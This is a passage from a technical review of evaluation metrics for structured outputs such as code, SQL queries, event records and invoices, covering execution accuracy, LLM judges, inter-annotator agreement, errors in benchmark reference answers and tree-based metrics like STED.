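Across all ten models, Spearman's rho with the share of problems solved is 0.90 for CodeBERTScore and 0.99 for BLEU, which reverses only one of the 45 pairs of models. On MBPP the figures are 0.82 and 0.90, respectively. BLEU, the older metric, therefore ranked the models better on both benchmarks, which is the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues' results would suggest.

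These correlations are high partly because the models differ so widely, since almost any metric can separate a model that solves 2% of the problems from one that solves 65%. But CodeBERTScore misranks even some models that differ widely. On HumanEval it ranks StarChat2 last, below two models that solve almost nothing. On MBPP it ranks CodeGemma last, just below WizardCoder, although CodeGemma solves 49.4% of the problems and WizardCoder solves 1.2%.

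CodeBERTScore does track how much editing an answer needs to match the reference, as measured by edit similarity (tau = 0.72). That may be useful to a programmer who plans to correct the code by hand, but it is much less useful if the code will run without anyone reading it.

### Wrong queries that pass

Running a query can also give the wrong verdict. Suppose a model omits the condition `active = 1` from the employee query. The query returns both Ana and Ben, so it fails. If Ben were not in the table, the same wrong query would return only Ana and pass. A small or uniform test database produces many such false passes. Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming SQL Complexity* that on sparse data, many different wrong queries return an empty result, which counts as correct if the reference also returns nothing.

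Unit tests have the same weakness. If a function should return the largest number in a list, and every test uses a list in ascending order, a function that returns the last number will pass. MBPP has only about three tests per problem.

One remedy is to run each query on more than one database. In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) generated many random databases and kept a small set that exercises every part of the reference query. A model's query has to return the same result as the reference on all of them. They checked 100 of the verdicts by hand and found no errors. Spider's official metric at the time wrongly rejected 2.5% of queries on average across 21 models, and 8.1% for the worst-affected model.

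Habibollah and Rafiei (2026), in *SynSQL*, had a language model write an extra database for each question, using only the question and the database's schema. Requiring the right result on both the original and the extra database lowered the accuracy of five systems on BIRD by 5.5 to 9.1 points but did not change their order. On Spider, however, the order of two systems changed. C3 led Graphix by 77.76% to 77.51% before the extra databases were added, but Graphix led by 74.37% to 72.05% with extra databases written by GPT-4.1-mini.

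*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) uses formal verification to search for a database on which the two queries return different results. For example, the conditions `id > 1` and `id > 2` agree on most tables, but they return different results on a table with a single row whose id is 2. The software translates both queries into logical constraints, and a solver looks for such a table up to a set size. It finds any counterexample within that size, but it cannot prove that two queries agree on every database. Under this test, the accuracy of ten systems on BIRD dropped by 11.3% to 14.2%, and their ranking changed substantially.

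Some of these drops occurred because the reference query was wrong, or because both queries were reasonable. One BIRD question asks how many male patients had a test between 1995 and 1997, were diagnosed with Behcet's disease and did not stay in hospital. The reference query counts examinations and the model's query counts patients. Both return 2 on the official database, but their results would differ if one patient had two examinations. A stricter test penalises the model here, although most readers would probably want the number of patients.

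### Useful queries that fail

Execution accuracy can also be too strict, because the scoring program compares the two results exactly. Zeng and colleagues note that, depending on the scoring program, a correct query can fail because its columns are in a different order or have different names.

An extra column has the same effect. *SQLMorph* (Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BIRD in which the question asks for the names of certain schools and their "full street address". The reference query returns the name and the street. A system called MAC-SQL selected the same schools but also returned the city and postcode. It scored 0, although its answer arguably fits the wording of the question better than the reference does.

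To give partial credit, Malekpour and colleagues compare the individual cells of the two results:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{matched cells}}{\text{cells in the output's result}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{matched cells}}{\text{cells in the reference's result}}$$

MAC-SQL returned everything in the reference, so its recall is 1. Two of its four columns were extra, so its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. The scoring program can ignore extra columns, which removes the penalty. The earlier Soft-F1 score, as defined in *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* (2026), gives similar credit for whole rows that match.

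Malekpour and colleagues then made single changes to correct queries. Execution accuracy was 0 for every altered query. Doubling a query's row limit lowered precision by 76 points and left recall unchanged, while halving it lowered recall by about 60 points and precision by at most 4. Changing the calculation, such as from a sum to an average, lowered both to zero. A developer can therefore tell from precision and recall whether a query returned too many rows, too few or the wrong numbers.

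They also scored three systems on the 410 BIRD questions that all three had failed. According to the paper, the systems ranked in the same order as under execution accuracy, with CHESS first, DIN-SQL second and MAC-SQL third. But its results put DIN-SQL above CHESS on recall in all four settings they compared, and on F1 in two of them. The ranking on these failed questions thus depends on how the program matches columns and cells.

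Partial credit has the same drawback here as in token F1, because a half-right result may be worthless to the person who asked. For example, a list of patients allergic to penicillin is dangerous if it has only half of the names. Malekpour and colleagues intend their scores for diagnosing faults during development, which avoids most of this problem.

### LLM judges of equivalence

An LLM judge can decide whether two queries mean the same thing without a database. Zeng and colleagues tested this on 77 pairs of queries from Dataverse, Microsoft's business data platform. Of these pairs, 56 were equivalent. Comparing the text after standardising its format recognised only 55% of the equivalent pairs, but it never accepted a pair that wasn't equivalent. GPT-4 recognised 89%, and 95% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent, but so were about a third of the pairs it rejected.

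They then wrote 160 harder pairs, half of them equivalent. To improve the method, they rewrote nested queries in a simpler form and had the model make up a small database, work out what each query would return, and repeat this with altered data. With GPT-4o as the judge, the share of equivalent pairs accepted rose from 61% to 95%, but the share of non-equivalent pairs accepted also rose, from 10% to 16%. These models are old now, and a current one might do better on both counts.

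LLM judges are most useful where execution is unreliable. Some databases now let a query call an AI model, for example to find the reviews that sound angry, and two runs of the same query may return different rows. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) compared several ways of scoring such queries against manual checks on two database systems. Execution accuracy agreed with the manual verdict 52.8% of the time on one system and 26.7% on the other, mainly because it rejected most of the correct queries. An LLM judge that explained each query before comparing them agreed 80.6% and 86.7% of the time. Judging by the percentages, the samples were only about 36 and 15 queries, but the gap is wide. Showing the execution results to a judge that used the imagined-database method made it less accurate, because the real results conflicted with the instruction to invent data.

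### Records that nothing can run

An extracted invoice can't be run, so there is no result to compare and these findings apply only in part. The link between similarity and correctness is probably weak for invoices too. BLEU and embedding-based metrics gave high scores to code with one decisive error because almost all of the text still matched, and the same happens with records. But the size of the effect does not carry over, because a program can be correct in many forms, while an invoice total has one right value and a few ways of writing it. A correlation of 0.16 on code is therefore weak evidence of how an embedding-based metric would do on country names, and GPT-4's 5.5% is not a reason to reject exact match on amounts.

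Execution accuracy is a form of exact match. Running a query removes differences in wording, but the program must then compare two tables of values, which are structured outputs too. The school query with two extra columns failed much as a record with two extra fields would. This supports comparing records value by value, since execution accuracy uses the same comparison.

Developers can still test a record by running the software that receives it. Running the payment program on both Acme records would show whether it accepts output A's variants, but would not reveal that output B's total is wrong.

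## What does human checking show about the metrics and the reference answers?

To validate a metric for outputs such as invoice records, researchers have several people judge each output in a sample, then compare the metric's results with those judgments. They also measure how often the people agree with one another, which gives them a standard for the metric. If trained annotators agree with one another on 89% of cases, a metric that agrees with them on 88% is about as reliable as one more annotator.

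### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. It can make a metric look better than it is. Suppose 100 extracted values failed exact match, and a person and an LLM judge each decide whether the values are nevertheless correct.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 60 | 10 | 70 |
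| Person rejects | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They give the same verdict on 80 values. But both accept 70% of the values, and two raters who each accepted 70% at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.52. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A judge that accepted all 100 values would agree with the person on 70 of them and have a kappa of 0.

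The same agreement percentage can therefore go with very different kappas. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, checked their LLM judge against a human consensus on 100 pairs and found 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.80. These figures imply chance agreement of about 25%, which is what four equally common verdicts would give. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, where people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, and found that 85% agreement went with a kappa of only about 0.48. Part of that gap probably arises because the MT-Bench percentage leaves out the cases that people called a tie.

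Neither statistic distinguishes wrong values that the judge accepted from correct values that it rejected. The judge in the table accepts 10 of the 30 wrong values and rejects 10 correct ones, and a company that pays invoices would care much more about the wrong values it accepted.

How high a judge's kappa should be depends on how well people agree on the same task. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used three annotations for each of 1,994 items and found an average kappa of 0.801 between people. Of 54 LLM judges, 27 reached the top tier, including GPT-4.1 at 0.792. A few scored slightly above the human average, which can happen if a model tends to give the verdict most people would give.

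The size of the sample also matters. If a metric is wrong in a share p of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains no error is (1 − p) to the power of n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a check of 50 cases, the size of Dwivedi and Soni's check of fuzzy matching, finds no errors, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is 5.8%. For 37 cases without an error, the number of substring matches that Colakoglu and colleagues checked, the bound is 7.8%. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without an error. These figures assume a random sample, so a check of fifty brand names would not establish the error rate for sizes or amounts.

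### The RAEE study of event extraction

The most thorough validation of this kind is of event extraction, in which a model turns a sentence into a small record. In "Acme fired its director on Monday", the *trigger* is "fired", and the *arguments* are Acme (the employer), the director (the person dismissed) and Monday (the time). Benchmarks usually count a trigger or argument as correct only if it exactly matches the words an annotator marked.

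*Beyond Exact Match: Semantically Reassessing Event Extraction by Large Language Models* (Lu, Mao, Lan and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a different paper from Dwivedi and Soni's, proposed an LLM judge called RAEE. The judge reads the passage, the predictions and the references. It decides whether each prediction is correct, which gives precision, and whether some prediction covers each reference, which gives recall. The prompt lists criteria for doubtful cases because benchmarks differ on, for example, whether "she" may stand for a person's name.

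To validate the judge, three professional annotators assessed 800 cases sampled from several event datasets, using the same instructions as the models. The comparison also included exact match and a text similarity measure, apparently the cosine similarity of embeddings, which counted a pair as a match at 0.5 or more. The figures below are percent agreement with the annotators.

| Method | Predicted triggers | Reference triggers | Predicted arguments | Reference arguments |
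|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with one another | 89.1 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 77.5 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 78.3 | 86.9 | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 63.6 | 71.6 | 75.6 | 71.9 |
| Text similarity | 50.7 | 84.8 | 63.8 | 75.8 |
| Exact match | 28.6 | 72.5 | 31.3 | 54.5 |

Exact match scores so low partly because Lu and colleagues left out the cases it had already passed. It therefore rejected everything in the sample, and its 28.6% agreement with the annotators is the share of predicted triggers that they rejected too. The event models in the study had an average exact-match precision of about 65%. If people accept every prediction that exact match passes, its agreement with them on all predictions would be around 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.286, or 75%, and GPT-4o's would be around 92%. GPT-4o would still agree with people more often, but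 by a much smaller margin than in the table.

The annotators accepted about 71% of the predicted triggers that exact match had marked wrong, and about 69% of the predicted arguments. So in event extraction, most of the answers that exact match counts as errors are acceptable. The share is probably lower for invoice totals, because triggers and arguments are phrases that an annotator could have marked in several ways.

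A program that accepted every case in the sample would have agreed with the annotators on 71% of the predicted triggers and 69% of the predicted arguments. Text similarity agreed with them less often on both, and its rank correlation with their verdicts was 0.13 for triggers and 0.17 for arguments, against 0.50 and 0.65 for GPT-4o. It did well on reference triggers, with a correlation of 0.71. These are usually single words known to be correct, so the metric only has to find a match. Judging whether a model's own output is right is harder, and it is the task that matters when a record may contain a wrong value.

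On predicted triggers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did worse than accepting everything would have. An LLM judge is therefore not necessarily better than a simple metric, and the choice of judge mattered as much here as the choice of method. All these judges are now old models.

### How the rankings changed under the judge

Lu and colleagues then used GPT-4o to rescore eight smaller models trained for event extraction and six general language models. These are the average F1 scores over seven datasets for the five models tested on finding triggers.

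| Model | Exact match (rank) | LLM judge (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| OneIE | 69.0 (1) | 83.7 (3) |
| Tagprime-C | 68.8 (2) | 85.5 (1) |
| CEDAR | 65.0 (3) | 80.4 (5) |
| DEGREE | 63.7 (4) | 84.3 (2) |
| Query&Extract | 63.3 (5) | 82.1 (4) |

Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.30, and four of the ten pairs are reversed. DEGREE scored below OneIE on every dataset under exact match but scores above it under the judge. DEGREE writes its answers as free text while OneIE labels words in the passage, so DEGREE has more ways to word a correct answer differently from the annotator. Generative models generally gained more from the judge (an average of 20.5 points for triggers, against 16.4 for the others), as expected from the algebra of variants and wrong values.

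That reversal depends on one dataset, though. Under the judge, DEGREE beats OneIE on only two of the seven datasets, and on one of these, M2E2, it leads by 11 points. Without M2E2, OneIE would still be ahead by about a point. For arguments, the three best models keep their order on average.

The general language models' scores changed much more. On arguments, Claude 3 Opus scored 20.2 by exact match and GPT-4o 15.9, but the judge gave GPT-4o 77.9 and Claude 72.7. The other four kept their order. PAIE, the best of the small trained models, scored 67.8 by exact match and 87.9 from the judge, so its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 52 points to 10. GPT-4o was much more capable at this task than its exact-match score suggested.

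GPT-4o judged its own outputs in this comparison, so some of its lead over Claude may come from bias toward them. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of factual questions, gives an idea of the size of this bias in a recent model. Three graduate annotators and GPT-5.6-Sol scored the answers of four models. GPT-5.6-Sol scored its own answers 2.0 points higher than the annotators did, and the other three models' answers 0.9 to 1.5 points higher. It still ranked the four models in the same order as the annotators, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.88. A bias of that size would not account for GPT-4o's lead of 5.2 points. But GPT-4o was a weaker judge, disagreeing with the annotators on about one argument in six, so a judge from a company with no model in the comparison would have provided better evidence.

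Lu and colleagues chose GPT-4o because it was fast. It judged one model on one dataset of about 1,170 items in 0.2 hours, for about $18. DeepSeek-R1 needed nearly six hours, and people would have taken 29 hours and cost $255.

### What later work found about LLM judges

Several groups have since repeated parts of this work. *BEMEAE* (Fane, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) compared nine trained models on two event datasets and likewise found that a more tolerant metric agreed better with people and changed the rankings. In one news report about an airstrike, the reference for the target was "the vehicles". Seven of the models answered "convoy", which is the same thing, and exact match marked all seven wrong. *BEMEAE* handles the simplest variants with rules, such as dropping articles and punctuation and splitting "weapons and explosives" into two answers. The automatic methods it tried on the remaining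 cases, including GPT-4, reached only fair agreement with people.

*SEOE* (2025) had three annotators judge whether the predicted and reference events matched in 791 pairs. They agreed with one another on 95.3% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.80. GPT-4o's rate of agreement with the annotators was less than one percentage point away from theirs, and its kappa differed by 0.025. GPT-4o was therefore close to a human annotator on the narrow question of whether two event descriptions match.

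The scoring program in *REGen* (Sharif, Gatto and colleagues, 2025) first accepts exact matches, then accepts pairs whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.85, and passes the rest to GPT-4o to judge. People checked 900 sampled verdicts from each step and disagreed with none of the exact matches, 14 of the embedding matches (1.6%) and 97 of GPT-4o's verdicts (10.8%).

The embedding step does well here because its threshold is strict. Among 500 test pairs, the error rate was 8.3% at a threshold of 0.75, 1.8% at 0.85 and zero at 0.95, although few pairs passed at 0.95. An embedding-based metric that accepts only near-copies is fairly safe, but it adds little to exact match.

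Of the 111 disagreements, 57 involved pronouns and other ways of referring to the same person, which rarely matter in an invoice. But 25 concerned numbers and dates. The program accepted a drug dose of "14 mg" for "6 mg", "18 April" for "20 April", and Thursday for Friday. Exact match would have rejected all three. The paper's headline figure of 87.67% alignment with people is lower than ordinary percent agreement would be, because it subtracts the error rates of all the steps from 100%. Sharif and colleagues use the same error rates to lower each model's score.

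Newer judges might make fewer mistakes about numbers, but a judge that does well on one task does not reliably do well on another. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, where each item has an objectively correct answer. On JudgeBench the judges' kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. So a judge's good record on chatbot answers is little guide to how well it will do on extracted dates.

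The same study measured two biases. The first is a preference for whichever answer comes first or second when a judge compares two. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost none of this, but Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the answer in its favoured position 62.5% of the time and Qwen 3 8B 69%, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Both repeated their verdicts almost perfectly when Norman and colleagues reran the comparisons, so a consistency check would not have revealed the bias. There is less room for this bias when a judge compares one record with a reference. The second bias, a preference for longer answers, was negligible in all 21 judges under the one prompt tested.

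### When people choose between the metrics

Another way to validate metrics is to show people the scores and ask which is fairest. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Generative Language Models in Information Extraction as Subjective Question Correction* for three extraction tasks with 800 samples each. Annotators read the input text and a model's output, saw its scores from several metrics, and picked the most reasonable score or scores.

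| Metric | Event triggers | Relations | Event arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 34.2% | 21.4% | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 45.2% | 49.5% | 51.4% |
| F1 | 50.0% | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| SQC-Score (LLaMA-2) | 57.1% | 61.4% | 67.1% |

Fan and colleagues found that people preferred conventional F1 to BERTScore by a wide margin on every task. Lu and colleagues found that the text similarity measure agreed with people better than exact match did, but their sample contained only outputs that had failed exact match. Fan and colleagues' sample contained all kinds of outputs, including many where a strict score of 0 or 1 was right and BERTScore, whose scores cluster near the top of its range, would have given a middling or high number. Their result shows that people find BERTScore's numbers unreasonable on extracted records, but it is weaker evidence about whether BERTScore would put the models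 in the wrong order.

Fan and colleagues propose a metric called SQC-Score. It uses a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 5,500 marked school exam answers and 4,500 synthetic ones, to pair each output item with a reference item of the same meaning. A second model then checks whether the source text supports the unpaired items. Those it judges supported earn partial credit, even though the annotators never wrote them down. Fan and colleagues checked 200 items that had earned this credit and found 80% of them correct.

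Annotators favored SQC-Score over F1 by only 4 to 7 points, but the two metrics can rank models differently. On event triggers, Alpaca had the highest F1 of four small language models, at 15.3, while the others scored between 7.0 and 8.6. Under SQC-Score it came last, at 27.3, while the others scored between 36.2 and 37.0. If the annotators' preference for SQC-Score is a guide, F1 ranked the worst of the four models first.

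*Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím, 2025) compared metrics with people's choices between models. The models had to list the claims in a reader's comment on a news article, including only claims that a fact-checker could verify. A program paired each model's claims with the reference claims to maximize total similarity, and an unpaired claim scored 0. Annotators saw two models' claim lists for the same comment and voted for the better one, or for both.

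The first three columns of scores below come from ordinary runs on 60 Czech comments. For the last three, the researchers told the models how many claims to find.

| Model | BERTScore | LLM judge (Phi-4) | Votes | BERTScore, count given | LLM judge, count given | Votes, count given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2 | 45.3 | 38 | 66.4 | 51.0 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 with context | 54.7 | 41.8 | 40 | 84.0 | 64.5 | 41 |
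| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 43.4 | 28 | 82.8 | 64.6 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 52.8 | 41.3 | 40 | 83.4 | 66.9 | 53 |

In the ordinary runs, every metric ranked GPT-4o mini first, including edit similarity and a second LLM judge, but people did not prefer it. The metrics favored it because it returned fewer surplus claims, each of which scored 0. The comments had about two reference claims each, and GPT-4o mini returned 0.4 too many on average, while GPT-4.1 returned 1.65 too many. When the models were given the number of reference claims, GPT-4o mini fell to last place on every metric and in the human votes.

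With the count given, the Phi-4 judge ranked the four models exactly as the people did, whereas BERTScore ranked GPT-4.1 with context first and the people ranked it third. But there were only 120 judgements in each setting, and BERTScore's top three are within 1.2 points of each other, so the judge's better match could be luck. The finding about surplus items is much firmer. It applies to any record that contains a list, such as the lines of an invoice, because scoring such a record also requires deciding how much to penalize an extra item.

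The study also gives reason for caution about using agreement between people as a benchmark. In a second set of 120 comments, two annotators worked on each, some writing in Czech and some in Slovak. Under edit similarity, the annotators agreed with each other less than every model agreed with them, partly because they had often written the same claim in different languages. The comparison also favoured the models, because each model was scored on the better of its matches with the two annotators. Makaiová and colleagues then found that one annotator had misunderstood the task. Without that person's work, agreement between people under the LLM judge rose from 47.7 to 51.8, above the best model's 49.8.

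### Errors in the reference answers

Misunderstandings like that one end up in reference answers, where they affect every metric. Suppose whoever typed the Acme reference swapped two digits and wrote 1520, when the total on the invoice is 1250. A model that reads the invoice correctly gets 0 for the total under exact match and token F1, and 0.5 under edit similarity. An embedding-based metric would deduct very little, but only because it also deducts very little when the model is wrong. An LLM judge given only the two records will reject the right answer too. Only a judge that also has the invoice could detect the mistake.

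Reference errors don't change how models rank if they lower every model's score equally, but they can when some models make the same mistakes as the annotators. Suppose 50 of 1,000 values have a wrong reference, and two models each match 912 of the 950 correct references. Model X reads 48 of the other 50 values correctly, so it is right on 960 values but scores 0.912. Model Y repeats the annotators' mistake on 40 of those 50 and reads 10 correctly, so it is right on only 922 values but scores 0.952.

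Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two of the most important tests of how well models write database queries. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 examined each question, its reference query and the database, and reported possible faults. Human experts then verified every report and looked for similar faults elsewhere. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from the BIRD benchmark, and in 76 of the 121 questions (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow whose reference queries are public. An earlier audit of BIRD Mini-Dev had found errors in 32.3%.

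Some of the errors are plain mistakes. One question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query also counts kindergarten. Another reference swaps latitude and longitude. In both benchmarks, more than half of the faulty examples involve a misunderstanding of the data or its layout. But the count also includes ambiguous questions, which make up 30% of the faulty examples in BIRD Mini-Dev. In seven Spider questions, a model had to strip quotation marks from its results to pass, although the question didn't mention this. Whether an ambiguous question counts as an error depends on the definition, so the share of reference queries that are flatly wrong is lower than 52.8%.

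To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and colleagues took a random 100 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that needed it, and ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on both versions. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from 7th place to joint first. MAC-SQL climbed from 14th to 5th, while Contextual-SQL fell from 1st to 7th and OpenSearch-SQL from 2nd to 11th. The ranking on the uncorrected sample was close to the ranking on the full set (rho = 0.85), so the 100 questions were representative. The rankings on the uncorrected and corrected versions had a correlation of only 0.32, which is too weak to distinguish from no relation with 16 systems.

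The two extreme cases, CHESS and SFT CodeS-15B, show how errors in the references had distorted the scores. In five questions, the annotators had forgotten the keyword DISTINCT, which makes a query count each item once, and CHESS had lost points for including it. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52% after the corrections. Three corrections that changed only the reference query turned its passes into failures, and in two of these it had left out DISTINCT, as the annotators had. It may have learned to do so during fine-tuning, from training examples with the same omission.

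Some of the re-ranking comes from changes to the inputs rather than the scoring. Jin and colleagues also rewrote 19 questions and 17 of the accompanying hints, which led the systems to write different queries. When people corrected only the reference queries, the resulting ranking correlated with the fully corrected one at rho = 0.59. With 100 questions, a score of 81% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the new order of systems with close scores is also uncertain. Still, a benchmark whose ranking changes this much after correction is a poor basis for choosing a system, however carefully its metric compares the results.

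The most common fault in references for extracted records seems to be omission. Han and colleagues manually sorted GPT-4's errors on four extraction tasks. Answers the annotators had not marked made up 48% of the errors on one task, 39% and 34% on two others, and 12% on the fourth. Some of these answers were wrong, but Lu and colleagues found that correct answers missing from the reference were one of the two main reasons exact match rejected predictions that people accepted. Omissions do the most harm in open-ended lists, where a model loses precision for each correct item it lists that the annotator overlooked. They do less harm in records with fixed fields, because the annotator had to fill in every field.

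Published figures for ordinary extraction records are scarce. In *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, Goh and Mueller (2025) examined public datasets of financial news, lease contracts and personal data for Cleanlab, which sells software that finds errors in data and used it for the audit. They report that all the datasets were full of wrong or inconsistent references, such as a type of information marked in one text but not in an equivalent one. The article gives examples but no error rates, so it can't be compared with the 52.8% for BIRD or the 3% of text records that Singh and colleagues estimated for their own benchmark. Even a 3% error rate, though, would matter for gaps as small as the half point of value accuracy between the two leading models in Singh and colleagues' benchmark.

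Goh and Mueller also released four datasets with corrected or new references and tested five models on them. The ranking of models still depended on the metric. On insurance claims, GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest share of correct fields (0.750) but the second-highest share of entirely correct records (0.333, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.400). GPT-5 had a higher share of correct fields (0.767) but a lower share of entirely correct records (0.300). These differences are small, and the scores are consistent with a test set as small as 30 records.

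Cleanlab's software and frontier models helped prepare the references. Such tools find mistakes that people miss, as o3 did for the SQL benchmarks, but they can also bias the test. If an auditor checks only the cases where a strong model disagrees with the reference, every correction raises that model's score, and the mistakes it shares with the annotators stay in the data.

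## Can a metric be built for structured data itself?

Even with perfect reference answers, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore would compare records as if they were sentences. A metric designed for records could instead compare them part by part, as a person would compare two invoices. *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction* (Chen, Gantt and colleagues, 2023) describes many existing metrics as matching the parts that two outputs have in common, then usually normalising the result. These metrics differ mainly in how they pair the parts and how much they deduct for a mismatch.

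### Tree edit distance

The oldest approach treats each record as a tree. *Tree edit distance* is the lowest total cost of turning one tree into another by deleting, inserting and relabelling nodes. *ASSESS* (2025), which compares formal mathematical statements, turns the distance into a similarity by dividing it by the size of the larger tree:

$$\text{similarity}(T_1,T_2) = 1 - \frac{\text{TED}(T_1,T_2)}{\max(|T_1|,|T_2|)}$$

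where |T| is the number of nodes in tree T.

The Acme reference has seven nodes: the record, its three field names and their three values. If every edit counts as 1 and field order doesn't matter, output A needs two relabellings ("Acme Limited" and "USA") and scores 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. Output B needs one and scores 0.86. Output A is correct but still scores lower, because a relabelling counts the same whether the new value is a synonym or a mistake.

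Tree edit distance is more useful for errors of position. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a user's address that appears at the top level of the record. The text is right, but the address is no longer attached to any user. They use tree edit distance only for this kind of error and report it separately from their content score.

Researchers disagree about whether order should matter. *JEDI* (2022), an edit distance for JSON, takes the order of array items into account but ignores the order of fields. *Tree edit distance for hierarchical data compatible with HMIL paradigm* (2022) treats arrays as unordered too. Ignoring order makes the distance much harder to compute: Drchal (2026), in *Object Aligner*, notes that unordered tree edit distance is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. The usual workaround is to require that separate branches of one tree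 match separate branches of the other, which reduces the problem to pairing up the children of each node.

### Pairing the lines of an invoice

Suppose an invoice has two lines: 10 packs of paper at 5 each and 2 toner cartridges at 60 each. A model lists the toner first and misreads the price of the paper as 6. The table shows how many of the three values (product, quantity, price) differ for each possible pair of lines.

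| | Output line 1: toner, 2, 60 | Output line 2: paper, 10, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference line 1: paper, 10, 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Reference line 2: toner, 2, 60 | 0 | 3 |

Pairing the lines by position gives 3 + 3 = 6 errors, one for each value. Pairing them crosswise gives 1 + 0 = 1 error, the misread price.

With two lines, a program can try both pairings, but ten lines allow more than 3.6 million. The *Hungarian algorithm*, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the pairing with the smallest total mismatch without trying them all. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of lines. If one list is longer, the program adds blank lines to the other, and any line paired with a blank counts as missing or invented.

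The pairing with the fewest mismatches is not always the right one. Suppose the reference has 5 pens at 12 and 8 pencils at 3, and a model swaps the numbers, giving 8 pens at 3 and 5 pencils at 12. Pairing the lines by product gives four wrong numbers and a score of 2/6. Pairing them by their numbers gives only two wrong names, so the metric uses that pairing and the score is 4/6.

Pairing items also ignores their order, even when it matters. Drchal took 300 correctly sorted lists and introduced controlled errors. Order-blind pairing gave a perfect score of 1.0 to every list whose items had only been rearranged, even if the list was completely reversed. An order-sensitive method averaged 0.74 after one swap of neighbouring items and 0.54 after four swaps. *Object Aligner* therefore has the developer specify in the schema whether each list's order matters.

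The choice of metric matters even more when developers use it to improve a system. Drchal had software rewrite prompts for sorting tasks to raise either an order-blind or an order-sensitive score. Prompts tuned on the order-sensitive score reached 0.81 to 0.98 on that score, while those tuned on the order-blind score reached only 0.39 to 0.59. The comparison favours the prompts tuned on the score it uses, but the low results still show that tuning on the order-blind score did not get the models to sort correctly.

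Arbitrary identifiers cause a similar problem. A staff record might number Alice 1 and Bob 2, then list 1 as the mentor of 2. A model that numbers them 91 and 94 and lists 91 as the mentor of 94 has given the same facts. *Object Aligner* first pairs the people by name and role, then uses the pairs to translate one numbering into the other. In a test on copies that differed only in their numbering, this method scored every copy 1.0, while comparing the numbers directly gave an average of 0.74.

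### STED step by step

STED (Semantic Tree Edit Distance) combines tree edits, optimal pairing and embeddings. Wang and colleagues at Amazon Web Services developed it to measure how much a model's answers to the same request vary, but it can also compare an output with a reference.

The program works out what it would cost to update each part of one record's tree to match a part of the other's:

$$\gamma_{\text{upd}} = w_s\,\gamma_{\text{struct}} + w_c\,\gamma_{\text{content}}$$

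The structure cost compares the embeddings of field names after splitting the names into words, so "userName" and "user_name" count as the same. The content cost compares strings by the cosine similarity of their embeddings and numbers by exact match. The weights w set the balance between the two costs.

At each level of the tree, the Hungarian algorithm pairs the children of the two nodes at the lowest total cost, and the program converts that cost into a similarity:

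$$\text{STED} = 1 - \min\left(1,\ \frac{d_{\text{matched}} + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{unmatched}}}{\max(|C_1|,|C_2|)}\right)$$

Here C₁ and C₂ are the two sets of children, d is the cost of the pairing, Δ is the difference in their sizes, and λ is 0.1.

Suppose the two weights are equal and the embeddings give both "Acme Limited" and "USA" a similarity of 0.9 to the reference (an invented figure). Output A then loses 0.05 on each, for a score of 1 − 0.1/3, or 0.97. Output B loses 0.5 on its total and scores 0.83. Because STED compares numbers exactly, it ranks A above B, as the accountant would. Exact match, token F1, BLEU and ROUGE-L all fail to do this.

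It does not protect against wrong strings. If a third output had the right total but gave the country as "United Kingdom", at a similarity of 0.8, it would lose 0.1 and also score 0.97, so STED would rate a wrong country as highly as two harmless variants.

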